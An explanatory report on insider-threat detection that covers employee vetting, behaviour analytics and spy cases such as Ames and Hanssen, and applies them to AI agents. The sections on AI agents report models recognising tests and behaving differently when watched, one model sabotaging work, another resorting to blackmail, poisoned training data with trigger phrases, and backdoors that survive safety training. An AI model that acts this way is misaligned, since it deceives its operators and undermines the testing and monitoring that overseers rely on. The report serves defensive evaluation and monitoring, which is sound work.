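Tests are more useful after an investigation has narrowed the field. If one of ten suspects is guilty, a suspect who fails the same sensitive test has a 36 percent chance of being guilty, instead of 0.5 percent, because the base rate is 100 times higher.

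Continuous vetting has the same weakness in a milder form. Its alerts are often accurate about events such as an arrest or a bankruptcy, but most people who go bankrupt aren't selling secrets. Nearly all alerts will therefore be false alarms if the aim is to find spies, though many more will be useful if the aim is to notice employees in difficulty.

### Fair treatment and support

An employer can also try to reduce the number of people who want to do harm by giving staff reasons to protect the organisation, alongside the usual rules and penalties. CERT researchers call this positive deterrence. It follows from the critical-path model, in which an employer's clumsy response can push a troubled employee further towards a hostile act.

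This approach largely avoids the base-rate problem. If a firm offers help to 1,606 employees with money troubles, eight of whom might otherwise have sold its secrets, the offer does the other 1,598 no harm. Suspending all of them would do serious harm.

The evidence that supporting staff reduces insider misbehaviour is thin. In exploratory work published in 2016, Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT examined a few insider incidents and surveyed organisations. They reported less misbehaviour by insiders where staff felt that their employer supported them. This is a correlation between organisations, so support may not be the cause. A firm that treats people well may also hire more carefully, and a firm may become harsher after a theft. Only a trial that introduced better support in some workplaces and not in others could separate these explanations, and serious insider crime is so rare that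 the trial would need a huge number of employees.

Rosalind Searle, a professor of organisational psychology at the University of Glasgow, and her team surveyed groups of workers in Britain and Italy about moral disengagement, the habit of redescribing harmful conduct so that it seems acceptable. She described the research in *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a public discussion with Paul Martin hosted by CREST, a British security-research centre. Moral disengagement was higher in organisations with a code of conduct. Searle suggests that a written code lets managers feel they have dealt with the matter, and she found informal ways of raising concerns more effective.

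Her results don't show that codes of conduct cause wrongdoing, since an organisation with a history of misconduct has good reason to write one. They also measure attitudes rather than acts such as theft or sabotage.

One of Searle's case studies shows how support can go wrong. Staff at a scientific organisation coped with a difficult colleague by joking with him, and nicknamed him "007". The joke finally gave him a place in the group, but she thinks it also encouraged him to behave like a threat, and he eventually became a serious one. Managers had changed in the meantime and missed the warning signs. Researchers pieced this single case together afterwards, so the nickname may have mattered less than it seems in hindsight.

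Martin said in the same discussion that early intervention will often mean looking after someone's welfare rather than disciplining them. That seems sensible for an employee with debts or a grievance, but less so for one who spies out of conviction, as Montes did.

### Vetting an AI agent

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before someone is trusted, such as screening, and measures that continue afterward. They find no exact equivalents of these measures for AI systems.

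| Check on a person | Nearest check on an AI agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Proof of which model, instructions and tools are running | Any of these can change overnight |
| CV and references | The developer's documentation and the model's reputation | The developer wants to sell the model |
| Nationality and associates | Where the developer built it, and on what data | Outsiders can rarely inspect the data |
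| Criminal record | A shared register of past incidents | Nobody keeps a complete one |
| Interview or probation | Tests in the intended role | The model may recognise a test |

Provenance is the record of where something came from and who has altered it. It matters for an AI model because a buyer can't find hidden training by reading the finished model. Chu cites research in which adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to the data that teaches a model to follow instructions let an attacker later steer its output with a trigger phrase.

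Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials", a list of every component that affects an agent's behaviour, including its model, standing instructions, starting memory and connected tools. Most entries come with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A company could compare the list with the version it tested. The proposal isn't an official standard, and it makes some of the most revealing entries optional, including where the model's later training data came from. A customer using a closed commercial model can't calculate a hash of it and has to rely on a certificate from the developer.

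The tools need checking as well, because vetting only the model can miss a compromised tool. In one incident that Chu describes, a compromised email connector added an outsider as a hidden recipient of messages that agents sent through it.

Developers commonly publish a model card, which describes a model's purpose and test results. Martin and Mercer compare it to a CV. Like a CV, it is written by someone who benefits from a good impression, so a careful buyer will want someone else to repeat the important tests.

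A general test score may also be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular post. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the circumstances where an agency will use it, with testers actively trying to provoke misconduct. A company that wants an agent to manage its payroll mailbox, for example, could give it a copy of the mailbox, the real standing instructions and imitation payment tools, then add a tempting shortcut or a conflict between two managers. The setting can change the results. In a study that Chu cites, leading models obeyed safety constraints in fewer than 60 percent of tasks when they had tools, well below their performance without them.

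Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define which behaviours would disqualify a model, in place of the guidelines that adjudicators apply to people. This would be stricter than a whole-person judgement, but mitigating circumstances such as youth or a difficult divorce don't apply to models. Retraining would be the closest equivalent to rehabilitation, and the developer would have to show that it had worked.

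### Testing again after changes

An updated model may behave differently from the vetted version, even if it keeps the same name. Chu cites evidence that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data is harmless. A test result therefore applies to one version of the model with one set of instructions and tools, and changing any of these is a reason to test again.

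An agent with a long-term memory can change without an update. In simulations that Chu cites, agents' behaviour had drifted noticeably after about 1,000 interactions. Chu treats the number as a rough guide, since real work may vary more or less than the simulation did. A busy customer-service agent could have that many interactions within a day, so retesting once a year would make little sense.

Pistillo and colleagues similarly want government agencies to confirm a model's reliability continuously, not just once when they buy it. Trusted Workforce 2.0 made the same change for people, though a model is much easier to retest than an employee.

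### When a model recognises the test

A tester can put a model through the same temptation 3,000 times overnight. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 situations on average, it has about a 95 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 3,000 independent trials.

This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would at work. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction q of real situations, recognises a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Each trial then exposes it with probability (1 − r)q. The table shows how many trials are needed for a 95 percent chance of catching a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of real situations.

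| Chance that the model recognises a test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 300 |
| 50% | About 600 |
| 90% | About 3,000 |
| 99% | About 30,000 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Recognition increases the number of test runs needed, but it defeats testing completely only in the last row. The calculation assumes that each run has an independent chance of being recognised. If a model always recognises a particular scenario, repeating that scenario will achieve nothing, and the tester has to write different ones.

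Current models recognise some tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote during the 2026 sabotage scenario that it might be in one. Such remarks are an imperfect measure, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Lynch and colleagues produced more informative evidence. When they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose. However, that blackmail scenario had been in the news, which may have made it unusually easy to recognise.

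Recognition doesn't always lead to good behaviour either, since Gemini still sabotaged the work in more than half of the runs in which it had made such a remark. The calculation above is therefore close to the worst case.

Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by building scenarios from real records of an agent's work, including irrelevant material and leaving out contrived details such as evidence of an affair in the inbox. They can also suppress the model's internal signs of recognition, but customers of closed commercial models don't have the access this requires. Suppression also changes the model being tested and may have other effects.

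### Can any test find an "agentic insider threat"?

Chu uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that learned the wrong goals in training and shows them only in real use. Chu concludes that testing before deployment can never detect such an agent, but this follows only because the definition requires the agent to pass every test.

Chu's claim holds only for a model in the last row of the table, one that detects every test anyone could devise and always behaves well during it. Nobody has shown that such a model exists.

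Some of Chu's arguments don't depend on the definition. One concerns dormant triggers, where a model behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or date. Testers can't try every possible trigger, so a clean record never proves that there isn't one. Chu cites experiments in which such behaviour survived standard safety training. Martin and Mercer also mention these experiments, and note that the researchers had deliberately trained the models to act maliciously. The results are good evidence that a planted trigger can survive, but much weaker evidence for the agentic insider threat as Chu defines it, in which ordinary training produces hidden goals by accident.

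If an agent drifts only after months of use, a test on its first day will miss the change. Vetting at entry missed Ding for the same reason. This supports testing again later, but it doesn't make the first test useless.

Chu's own remedies also weaken the claim. For dormant triggers, the survey recommends interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which developers can use to evaluate a model before deployment. The method is still unreliable. In one study that Chu cites, detectors that read agents' internal activity identified secret cooperation perfectly when it resembled the examples they had learned from, but did considerably worse when it didn't.

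The survey concludes that defenders should rely more on monitoring agents as they work. Yet Chu also says that monitoring can't detect a dormant trigger until it fires, and even then may not distinguish the result from normal behaviour. That last point seems too pessimistic, because a defender can notice an agent suddenly copying a whole customer database, whatever triggered it.

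## Monitoring behaviour for signs of misuse

Vetting did not stop Ana Montes, and an AI agent may pass every test its buyer can think of. An organisation can also monitor how people and programs use their access. The usual method is behaviour analytics, in which software learns each account's normal activity and alerts someone when the account departs from it. This software has to distinguish misuse from ordinary work, unlike a honeytoken, which is a decoy file that nobody has any reason to open.

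### From logs to an alert

The software first collects logs of who logged in, when and from where, which files they opened and whom they emailed. Different systems may know the same person by an email address, a username and a badge number, so someone has to match these up.

The software then turns the logs into features, which are numbers that describe an account's activity each day. Examples are the number of files opened, the share of them outside the person's own projects, and the amount of data sent out of the company. The choice of features limits what the software can detect. For example, a count of files copied to USB drives would have missed Linwei Ding's uploads.

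The next step is a baseline, which Gardner and colleagues recommend setting for staff and networks alike. Suppose an engineer named Elena opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far her days usually fall from her average. Her score for any day is:

(files opened − 40) / 10

A day with 90 files scores 5. If her daily counts followed a bell curve, she would have a day that busy by chance about once in 3.5 million days. But real work is less regular, and an audit or a new project could easily explain 90 files.

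The software therefore also compares her with her peers. If her whole team averages 85 files that week because of a deadline, again with a standard deviation of 10, her score against her colleagues is only 0.5. A peer baseline also helps detect people who were dishonest from the start, because their own baseline includes the misconduct. But it would probably not have exposed Montes, because her fellow Cuba analysts read similar reports.

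Finally, the software passes high scores to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) gives the example of an authorised user at a healthcare organisation who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Software that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag this person, and an analyst who knows the user's job will dismiss the alert.

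### Adding up small deviations

A patient thief can stay below any daily limit. If Elena opens two extra files a day, her score averages 0.2, which is lost in the normal variation of her work. A cumulative-sum detector looks for such small, persistent changes by keeping a running total:

new total = old total + today's score − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose the allowance is 0.1. An honest employee's scores average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling her total back down. Elena's total grows by 0.1 a day on average and eventually reaches the level that sets off an alarm.

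If the company sets that level at about 15, an honest employee will reach it by chance roughly once in 1,000 working days. By a standard approximation, Elena will reach it after about 110 working days on average, when she has opened about 220 extra files. A rule that judged each day separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 520 days to flag her. These figures assume that daily counts follow a bell curve and that one day's count doesn't affect the next.

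Five months is still a long time, and the detector may never catch her if it recalculates its baseline from recent weeks. Such a baseline can adapt to changes in people's jobs, but someone who increases her copying gradually will raise her own average, so her scores will stay low. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but produces a false alarm whenever someone's job changes.

### How many alerts analysts can handle

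Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent accounts each day. In a company with 10,000 accounts, that means about 10 false alarms a day. Over a year of 250 working days, about 22 percent of honest employees would be flagged at least once. Because harmful insiders are rare, nearly all the alarms would point to innocent people, as with the polygraph.

This calculation covers a single feature. If the software tests 20 unrelated features, each with the same 0.1 percent rate, about 2 percent of accounts will exceed at least one limit on any given day, and the company will get nearly 200 false alarms.

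In a survey by Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, just over half of respondents said they typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repairs. If each of the ten false alarms took four hours of an analyst's work, five analysts would spend their whole day on them. The burden is probably lower, because false alarms need no repairs and some of the four hours may be spent waiting.

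One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only when several kinds of log support it. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested this on simulated company data. A detector based on simple rules and thresholds produced about 80 false alarms a day, while one that required supporting evidence from behaviour, email and the order of events produced about six. Another detector produced less than one false alarm every two days, but it found almost none of the insiders.

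### Detection results on simulated companies

Companies rarely release their employees' logs, so researchers mostly test detectors on synthetic logs. CERT publishes the most widely used set, which is separate from its collection of real cases. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 peer-reviewed studies from 2013 to 2025 that applied machine learning to the synthetic set.

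According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), 7,316 of the nearly 33 million activities recorded in release 4.2 of CERT's dataset are malicious, or about one in 4,500.

The newer Chimera dataset (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play the employees of a game developer, a financial firm and a medical institution. Each employee has a role and a personality, plans a daily schedule, attends meetings and writes emails. Some also have orders to carry out an attack while keeping up their normal work.

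| Dataset | Simulated users | Malicious cases | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT release 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 users | 18 months |
| CERT release 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 users | 18 months |
| Chimera | 20 in each of three organisations | 15 kinds of attack | One month |

Yu and colleagues trained four existing detectors on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, using release 6.2 of the CERT data. They measured precision (the share of flagged cases that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks the detector flagged). The F1 score combines the two into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect.

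The four detectors had F1 scores of 0.907 to 0.955 on the CERT data and 0.691 to 0.823 on Chimera. The paper's abstract gives averages of 0.99 and 0.83, each higher than any individual score for that dataset in this comparison, so the individual scores are safer to rely on.

The researchers also trained the detectors on CERT data and tested them on Chimera. Three of the four flagged every case as an attack, so they caught all the attacks but would be useless in practice. The fourth caught 70 to 75 percent of the attacks, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. A company that buys a detector trained elsewhere and doesn't retrain it might get similar results.

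### Why high scores may not carry over to a real workplace

Attacks are far too common in these tests. In release 4.2, 7 percent of the staff are malicious, partly because CERT filled that release with many instances of each attack. When Yu and colleagues moved detectors from CERT to Chimera, a detector that flagged everything was right 30 percent of the time, so 30 percent of the test cases were attacks. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the detector works just as well. An F1 score from such a test is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a real company would get.

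A detector may also learn patterns specific to the simulation. CERT's innocent employees follow repetitive rules, and their emails are mostly meaningless strings of words, so an attack inserted by hand may stand out more than a real one would. Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate samples of log entries for realism on a scale of 1 to 5. CERT's logs averaged 1.78, Chimera's averaged 4.20, and logs from real students in a five-day security competition averaged 4.25.

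*OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, points out that the CERT data contains none of the chat threads and software tickets found in a modern company's systems. The CERT data also has no insiders who manipulate colleagues or gather files in several stages before taking them.

Chimera's employees are also simulated. The experts rated log entries separately, so their ratings don't show whether a month of someone's work is believable. When DeepSeek's model played the staff, they often worked late into the night, apparently because they got stuck repeatedly revising documents. A team of 20 also gives a detector few peers to compare each person with. Real insiders try to avoid detection in ways a simulation may not include, as Ding did when he had an intern scan his badge.

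In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers insert fictional attacks into records of real people's computer use. False-alarm counts from such data are more believable because the innocent activity is real. But researchers still have to invent the attacks, and if one of the real users were stealing, the test would count a correct alarm about her as a false alarm.

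### What changes when the account belongs to an AI agent

A 3 a.m. login may be suspicious for an accountant, but an AI agent may routinely work all night. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that an agent can also contact dozens of services within seconds. The article comes from an employee of Exabeam, which sells behaviour analytics, but the point is hard to dispute. A monitoring system that uses a baseline learned from people would constantly flag such an agent.

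Agents can have baselines too, though some are unstable. A program that only runs a nightly backup is more predictable than an employee. A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, so it might open five files for one request and 500 for a similar one, and an update to its model can suddenly change its behaviour.

According to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*, 43.6 percent of the 525 people in Abnormal AI's survey had difficulty defining a baseline for agents. Yet about 72 percent said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people. Only about half kept baselines for AI agents, while 76 percent kept them for employees' logins. These answers are hard to reconcile unless many respondents took "non-human identities" to mean simple service accounts.

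Comparing an agent's actions with its task may work better. There may be no good way to judge whether 500 files is a lot for a particular agent, but an agent that has to summarise one invoice plainly does not need the salary records.

Shared accounts create a different problem, because an agent's legitimate activity can hide a person's misuse. Suppose Elena starts an agent that runs under her account on two days out of five and opens 1,000 files each time. The account's average rises from 40 files a day to 440, and its standard deviation from 10 to about 490. If Elena then opens 90 files on a day when the agent is idle, her score is −0.7 instead of 5, and the software can no longer detect her copying. Giving Elena and the agent separate identities would prevent this.

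An agent's speed leaves an analyst less time to step in. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security vendor, respondents said they took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and eight more to respond, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). An agent that copied ten files a second would have about 250,000 of them after seven hours. Monitoring software may therefore have to suspend an agent's credential first and let a person decide afterwards. A company can reasonably act on weaker evidence against an agent than against an employee, because a mistaken suspension delays the agent's work but could leave an employee with a lasting grievance.

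The investigation that follows depends on the logs. An entry that reads "Elena opened the payroll file" could refer to Elena, to her agent doing what she asked, or to her agent following text that a stranger planted. To tell these apart, the log has to tie the action to both the agent and the user. A useful entry would include:

- the agent's identity and the version of its model and instructions
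- the person who assigned the task, and what the task was
- whose permissions the agent used, and any other agent that passed the work along
- the action, the file and the time
- any outside text the agent had read before it acted

In an attack like EchoLeak, an investigator could use the outside text to trace the leaked files back to the attacker's email. Short-lived agents are harder to trace. One security chief, discussing Abnormal AI's findings, gave the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that may be gone when the job is over. A security team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it. The agent's log therefore has to be saved elsewhere before the machine shuts down.

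In Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, Raj Koo of DTEX recommends also logging an agent's reasoning to capture the intent behind its actions. This could give investigators leads, but the blackmail experiments showed that a model's stated reasons may have little effect on what it does. Detailed logs also copy any confidential material the agent read, so thieves could steal it from the logs too.

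### Where the 44 percent figure comes from

*Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop article by Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, reports that 44 percent of organisations have minimal or no visibility of what their AI agents do. Barlet attributes the figure to a bulletin from DCSA, the federal background-check agency, which makes it sound like an official finding about government. However, it appears to come from a commercial survey of organisations around the world.

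That survey is the 2026 edition of the Ponemon Institute's study of insider costs, which DTEX sponsors. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) gives the visibility result only as "nearly half". It reports 44 percent for a different question, whether malicious use of AI agents would increase the risk of data theft. Both results may be 44 percent, or someone may have attached the number to the wrong finding.

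Even if the number is right, it comes from 354 organisations that had all experienced a serious insider incident, as in Ponemon's earlier surveys. The interviews ended in September 2025, and companies have started using many more agents since then.

Other surveys differ widely on how organisations treat AI agents. In Ponemon's, 19 percent of respondents classed agents as equivalent to human insiders, while in Trellix's, 78 percent included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. Differences in wording and date may explain much of that gap. Trellix's respondents also needed about 15 hours to detect and respond to an incident, while Ponemon's took an average of 67 days to contain one. This difference is harder to explain, but the two groups probably had different kinds of incident in mind, and many respondents may have been guessing.

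### The team that judges an alert

An analyst looking at Elena's 90 files can tell which folders they came from but may not know why she opened them. Her manager might know that she changed projects on Monday. Human resources would know whether she had resigned, and a lawyer could say whether the company may read her messages.

CISA published guidance in January 2026 on forming a team to manage insider threats. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists the suggested members as insider-threat analysts and staff from human resources, legal, information security, physical security and operations. The team can also call on outside help, including police, investigators and mental-health professionals. CISA wants the team to have a clear leader, meet routinely and train in subjects such as threat assessment and data privacy.

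A team is more likely than a lone analyst to find the innocent explanation, but its members may also persuade each other that an innocent person is guilty. If human resources mentions Elena's divorce and her poor review before anyone has examined the files, ordinary behaviour may look sinister, because so many troubles are on the critical-path model's list of warning signs. The analyst could guard against this by writing down a first judgement based on the logs alone.

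When an alert concerns an AI agent, the team also needs someone who knows what the agent is for. DTEX recommends giving every agent a named owner. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI told IT Brew that the owner should help define the agent's normal behaviour, but that many companies deployed agents before they had any such controls.

### Objections on privacy, whistleblowing and resentment

Behaviour analytics requires detailed records of everyone's work to find a very few offenders. Privacy, legal and compliance limits were the most common barrier to detection in Trellix's survey, at 46 percent. Employees might see these limits as protection, and Trellix has reason to call them a barrier because it sells detection tools.

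CISA advises teams to keep strict confidentiality, store records securely and share information only with those who need it. A company can go further by replacing names with codes until a person's risk score is high enough to justify an investigation, deleting old logs, and recording every search analysts make, so that there is a record if an analyst looks up a former partner. Codes give less protection to people whose records are easy to recognise, such as the only lawyer in a small office.

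Whether monitoring is worth the intrusion depends on how much harm it prevents, and the evidence on that is poor. DTEX reports that organisations with an insider-risk programme prevented an average of seven incidents a year and saved $8.2 million. These figures are the organisations' own estimates of incidents that didn't happen, and they imply that each would have cost about $1.2 million, while actual incidents cost less than $800,000 on average. DTEX also finds that incidents cost less when organisations contain them quickly, but small incidents probably cost less and take less time to contain anyway.

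Monitoring poses a particular risk to lawful whistleblowers, because gathering evidence of wrongdoing can look like theft. A hospital clerk who suspects fraudulent billing might open hundreds of records outside her usual work, copy them and send them to a regulator. A monitoring system would give her a high risk score, and the managers who receive the alert might be the people she is reporting.

Executive Order 13587, which created the federal insider-threat programmes, forbids them to try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But analysts can't apply that rule until they know what an employee is doing, and by then they have already detected the disclosure. An employer could reduce the risk to whistleblowers by excluding messages to regulators and inspectors from monitoring, and by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review any alert before the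 employee's managers hear of it. Evidence that these measures work in practice is hard to find.

Monitoring could also create the grievances it is meant to detect, because a harsh response from the employer is one of the steps on the critical path to a hostile act. If a fifth of honest employees set off a false alarm every year, how the company questions them matters a great deal.

Koo suggests responding to careless use of AI tools with a reminder on the employee's screen at the moment of risk, instead of blocking the tools. A reminder seems less likely to offend than an interview with security. He credits the approach with cutting the time to contain an incident from 81 days to 67, but 67 days is the average for all the organisations in Ponemon's survey. To show that reminders work, he would need to compare the companies that use them with those that don't.

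## Counterintelligence methods for finding a concealed insider

A counterintelligence investigation aims to expose espionage or sabotage by an adversary. It usually starts with a loss, whereas monitoring starts with unusual activity. For example, a foreign government might arrest an informant, or a competitor might start selling a part that only one laboratory knew how to make. Investigators then work out who could have given the secret away.

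This approach can catch an insider whose daily work looks normal, as Ana Montes's did. Its main drawback is that the harm comes first. An investigation usually involves these steps, although they overlap in practice:

1. List the secrets that the adversary seems to have learned, and when.
2. Find out who had access to each one before that date.
3. Narrow the list with other evidence, such as money, travel and contacts.
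4. Test the remaining suspects with controlled information: give one suspect something that nobody else has, and see whether the adversary reacts to it.
5. Decide whether to keep watching the main suspect or to stop him.
6. Assess the damage.

### Matching losses with access

Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and shares each secret with 100 of them, selected independently for each secret. The first leak leaves 100 suspects. After a second leak, only about ten innocent employees will have known both secrets. After a third, about one innocent employee will remain on the list with the spy.

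In practice, the list of suspects shrinks more slowly, because people who work at neighbouring desks tend to know the same secrets. The method also needs reliable records of who had access, and it assumes that one person caused all the losses. If two spies each gave away half of the secrets, investigators looking for someone who knew all of them could clear both spies. There may also be no spy, since an adversary can intercept messages or follow a careless officer to a meeting.

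American investigators ran into all these difficulties after 1985, when the CIA and the FBI began losing their informants in the Soviet Union.

### How investigators found Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames was in charge of counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division, so he could learn about almost any Soviet official who was secretly helping the agency. In May 1985 the KGB paid him $50,000, and on June 13 he gave it documents that identified more than ten of the best CIA and FBI informants. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he carried the papers out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer checked what employees took home. The Soviets executed ten of the agents he betrayed.

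The KGB arrested so many informants so quickly that the CIA soon knew something was wrong. One explanation was that Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee who had also sold secrets, had betrayed them. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in August 1985, had provided the clue that exposed Howard. But by mid-1988, investigators had counted 16 lost informants. Howard had known about three of them and might have known about seven more, which left six he could not have betrayed.

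The CIA still took years to draw up a list of suspects. In late 1985, it tested whether the KGB was reading its communications and saw no reaction. A senior official then reviewed the losses and attributed each one to a separate mistake, which would have required an extraordinary run of bad luck. In October 1986, the agency set up a four-person team, which looked for patterns but didn't make a formal list of suspects. It also never thoroughly compared the lost cases with those that had survived, though the differences might have offered clues.

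The KGB worked to keep the investigators confused. It spread the story that Howard was to blame, and had at least one arrested informant contact someone in the United States as if he were still free. In 1988, one of its officers told the CIA that poor technique had caused five of the losses. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary that Mark Reagan edited for the Defense Department, quotes the historian Nigel West as writing that there is "some evidence" that the KGB used false clues to divert Western searches for its spies. The Ames case is strong evidence that it did.

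In November 1989, a colleague reported that Ames seemed to be living beyond his means. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. By January, the Treasury had found three large transactions in his name. The investigator then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and after he returned he had to follow other leads. Ames told people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich. In 1991, a CIA officer in Bogotá seemed to confirm this, based on very limited information. Ames had also passed a polygraph test that spring, and the investigators put the inquiry on hold.

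INSA's *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021) lists unexplained affluence as a warning sign, but affluence is weak evidence by itself. In 1988, the CIA began a year-long investigation of an employee who was spending far more than their salary. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance.

Two FBI agents joined two CIA officers in a new unit in 1991. They found 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention, relying, they admitted, more on judgment than on method. They all listed Ames, though some thought other people more suspicious. In 1992, the unit obtained Ames's bank records, which eventually showed about $1 million in transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits that his salary couldn't explain. Many of the deposits matched the dates of his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat whom he was supposedly assessing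 as a possible informant. This was much better evidence than the house, because an inheritance was unlikely to explain deposits that coincided with those meetings.

The unit investigated the finances of only one of the 29 priority suspects, Ames, and compiled a detailed chronology only for him. This saved time because he was guilty, but focusing on one person this way can be disastrous if that person is innocent.

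The two agencies might also have caught him sooner. Three years after the arrest, the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the CIA had failed to refer its suspicions of late 1989 properly to the FBI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Cia Blamed For Soviet Spy's Success*. In 1994, after the arrest, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that CIA Director James Woolsey had called his agency's cooperation with the FBI "exemplary".

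### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's wrong suspect

After Ames's arrest, the FBI began looking for another mole, or spy inside an intelligence service. It soon decided that the mole worked for the CIA, but he was an FBI agent, Robert Hanssen, who had been selling secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979.

The FBI could not have found Hanssen by checking who had access to the cases it lost. In late 1986, it learned that the KGB had arrested its two best Soviet informants, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, whom both Ames and Hanssen had betrayed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) explains that the FBI controlled its documents so poorly that a task force couldn't tell which employees had known about the two men. The task force investigated nobody, then reported finding no evidence of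 a Soviet spy in the FBI. The joint unit that identified Ames finished its work in 1993. Its report listed about 40 CIA employees with access to the lost cases but had no comparable list for the FBI.

The FBI's main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer whose name the public version of the review omits. Kelley had worked on the case of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, and the mole had betrayed that investigation. It was therefore reasonable to investigate Kelley, but Hanssen had also known about the case.

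The investigators then interpreted almost everything as evidence against Kelley. They found a map he had drawn of his jogging route in a park and took it for a plan of places to leave packages for the Russians. They sent a stranger to his door to warn him of his coming arrest and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit, as an innocent officer should, and they took this as a sign of his skill. Fleeing would also have counted as a sign of guilt, so the test could not clear him.

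The CIA put Kelley on leave for more than a year. The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated his guilt as certain, although several senior FBI managers seriously doubted it. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to him. The list of people with access was a good starting point, but the investigators could not determine from it which person was a spy.

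The FBI missed several signs that pointed to Hanssen. In 1990, his brother-in-law, who was also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash and told a supervisor, who did nothing. Hanssen deposited KGB money in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 1999, he came across the search for the mole in the FBI's case system, learned within a day that Kelley was the suspect, and decided to warn the KGB to save Kelley. He also searched the system for his own name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages. The system could record such searches, but the FBI didn't review the records unless someone had already made an allegation.

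A foreign source finally identified Hanssen in late 2000. The FBI had reportedly paid a former KGB officer $7 million for material that included a recording of the spy's voice. Investigators expected the voice to be Kelley's but recognized it as Hanssen's.

Such sources can solve a case that other methods cannot, but investigators can't count on finding one. The CIA and the FBI began trying in 1987 to recruit Soviet officers who knew why the informants had been lost, but by 1994 they had achieved only marginal results. Sources can also be wrong or dishonest. In 1991, the Ames investigators lost time on a report about another mole. A CIA officer had probably invented the report to advance his career or make money.

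### James Angleton's search for moles

James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974. He had reason to worry about moles, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet spy. In December 1961, the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in Helsinki and told the CIA that it had a mole. He thought the mole's name began with K and that he had served in Germany.

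The description fitted Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had lost a leg in the Second World War. He was innocent, but the agency forced him out in 1963. The search spread to other officers, some of whom spent years in minor posts without learning why. Angleton never found a mole on the CIA's staff. Congress later passed a law allowing the agency to compensate officers whose careers the search had damaged.

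Golitsyn also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, arrived in 1964 with a different story, the CIA suspected a trick and imprisoned him for more than three years without trial. It later accepted him as genuine, though some retired officers never did. The suspicion also made it hard for the CIA to recruit Soviet informants, much as a real mole would have wanted, because its officers could dismiss any volunteer as a plant.

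The CIA overcorrected after Angleton's search. By the 1980s, a presidential advisory board found that the agency's Soviet division could hardly imagine that one of its own officers might be a spy. Memories of the search probably contributed to this disbelief, and so to the slow response when Ames began to betray informants.

Investigators can do much less harm if they treat a person's place on the list only as a reason to look further. Even the CIA's successful list of 29 people included 28 who, as far as anyone knows, had not caused the losses.

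### Marked copies

A list of people with access to a document can't show which of them leaked it. An organisation can sometimes identify the leaker by giving each reader a slightly different copy, a method often called a canary trap.

Suppose 1,000 people will receive a memo. Its author finds ten places where either of two phrases would do, such as "begin" or "start", and "about 40" or "roughly 40". Each place doubles the number of possible versions, so ten places give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough for every recipient to get a different one. Nine would give only 512.

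The author numbers the readers and writes each number as ten binary digits. A 0 means the first phrase and a 1 means the second. Reader 613, for example, has the number 1001100101 and gets the second phrase in places 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10. If a newspaper prints the whole memo with that pattern, the text came from reader 613's copy. If the newspaper quotes only a passage with six of the ten places, up to 16 readers received the same wording.

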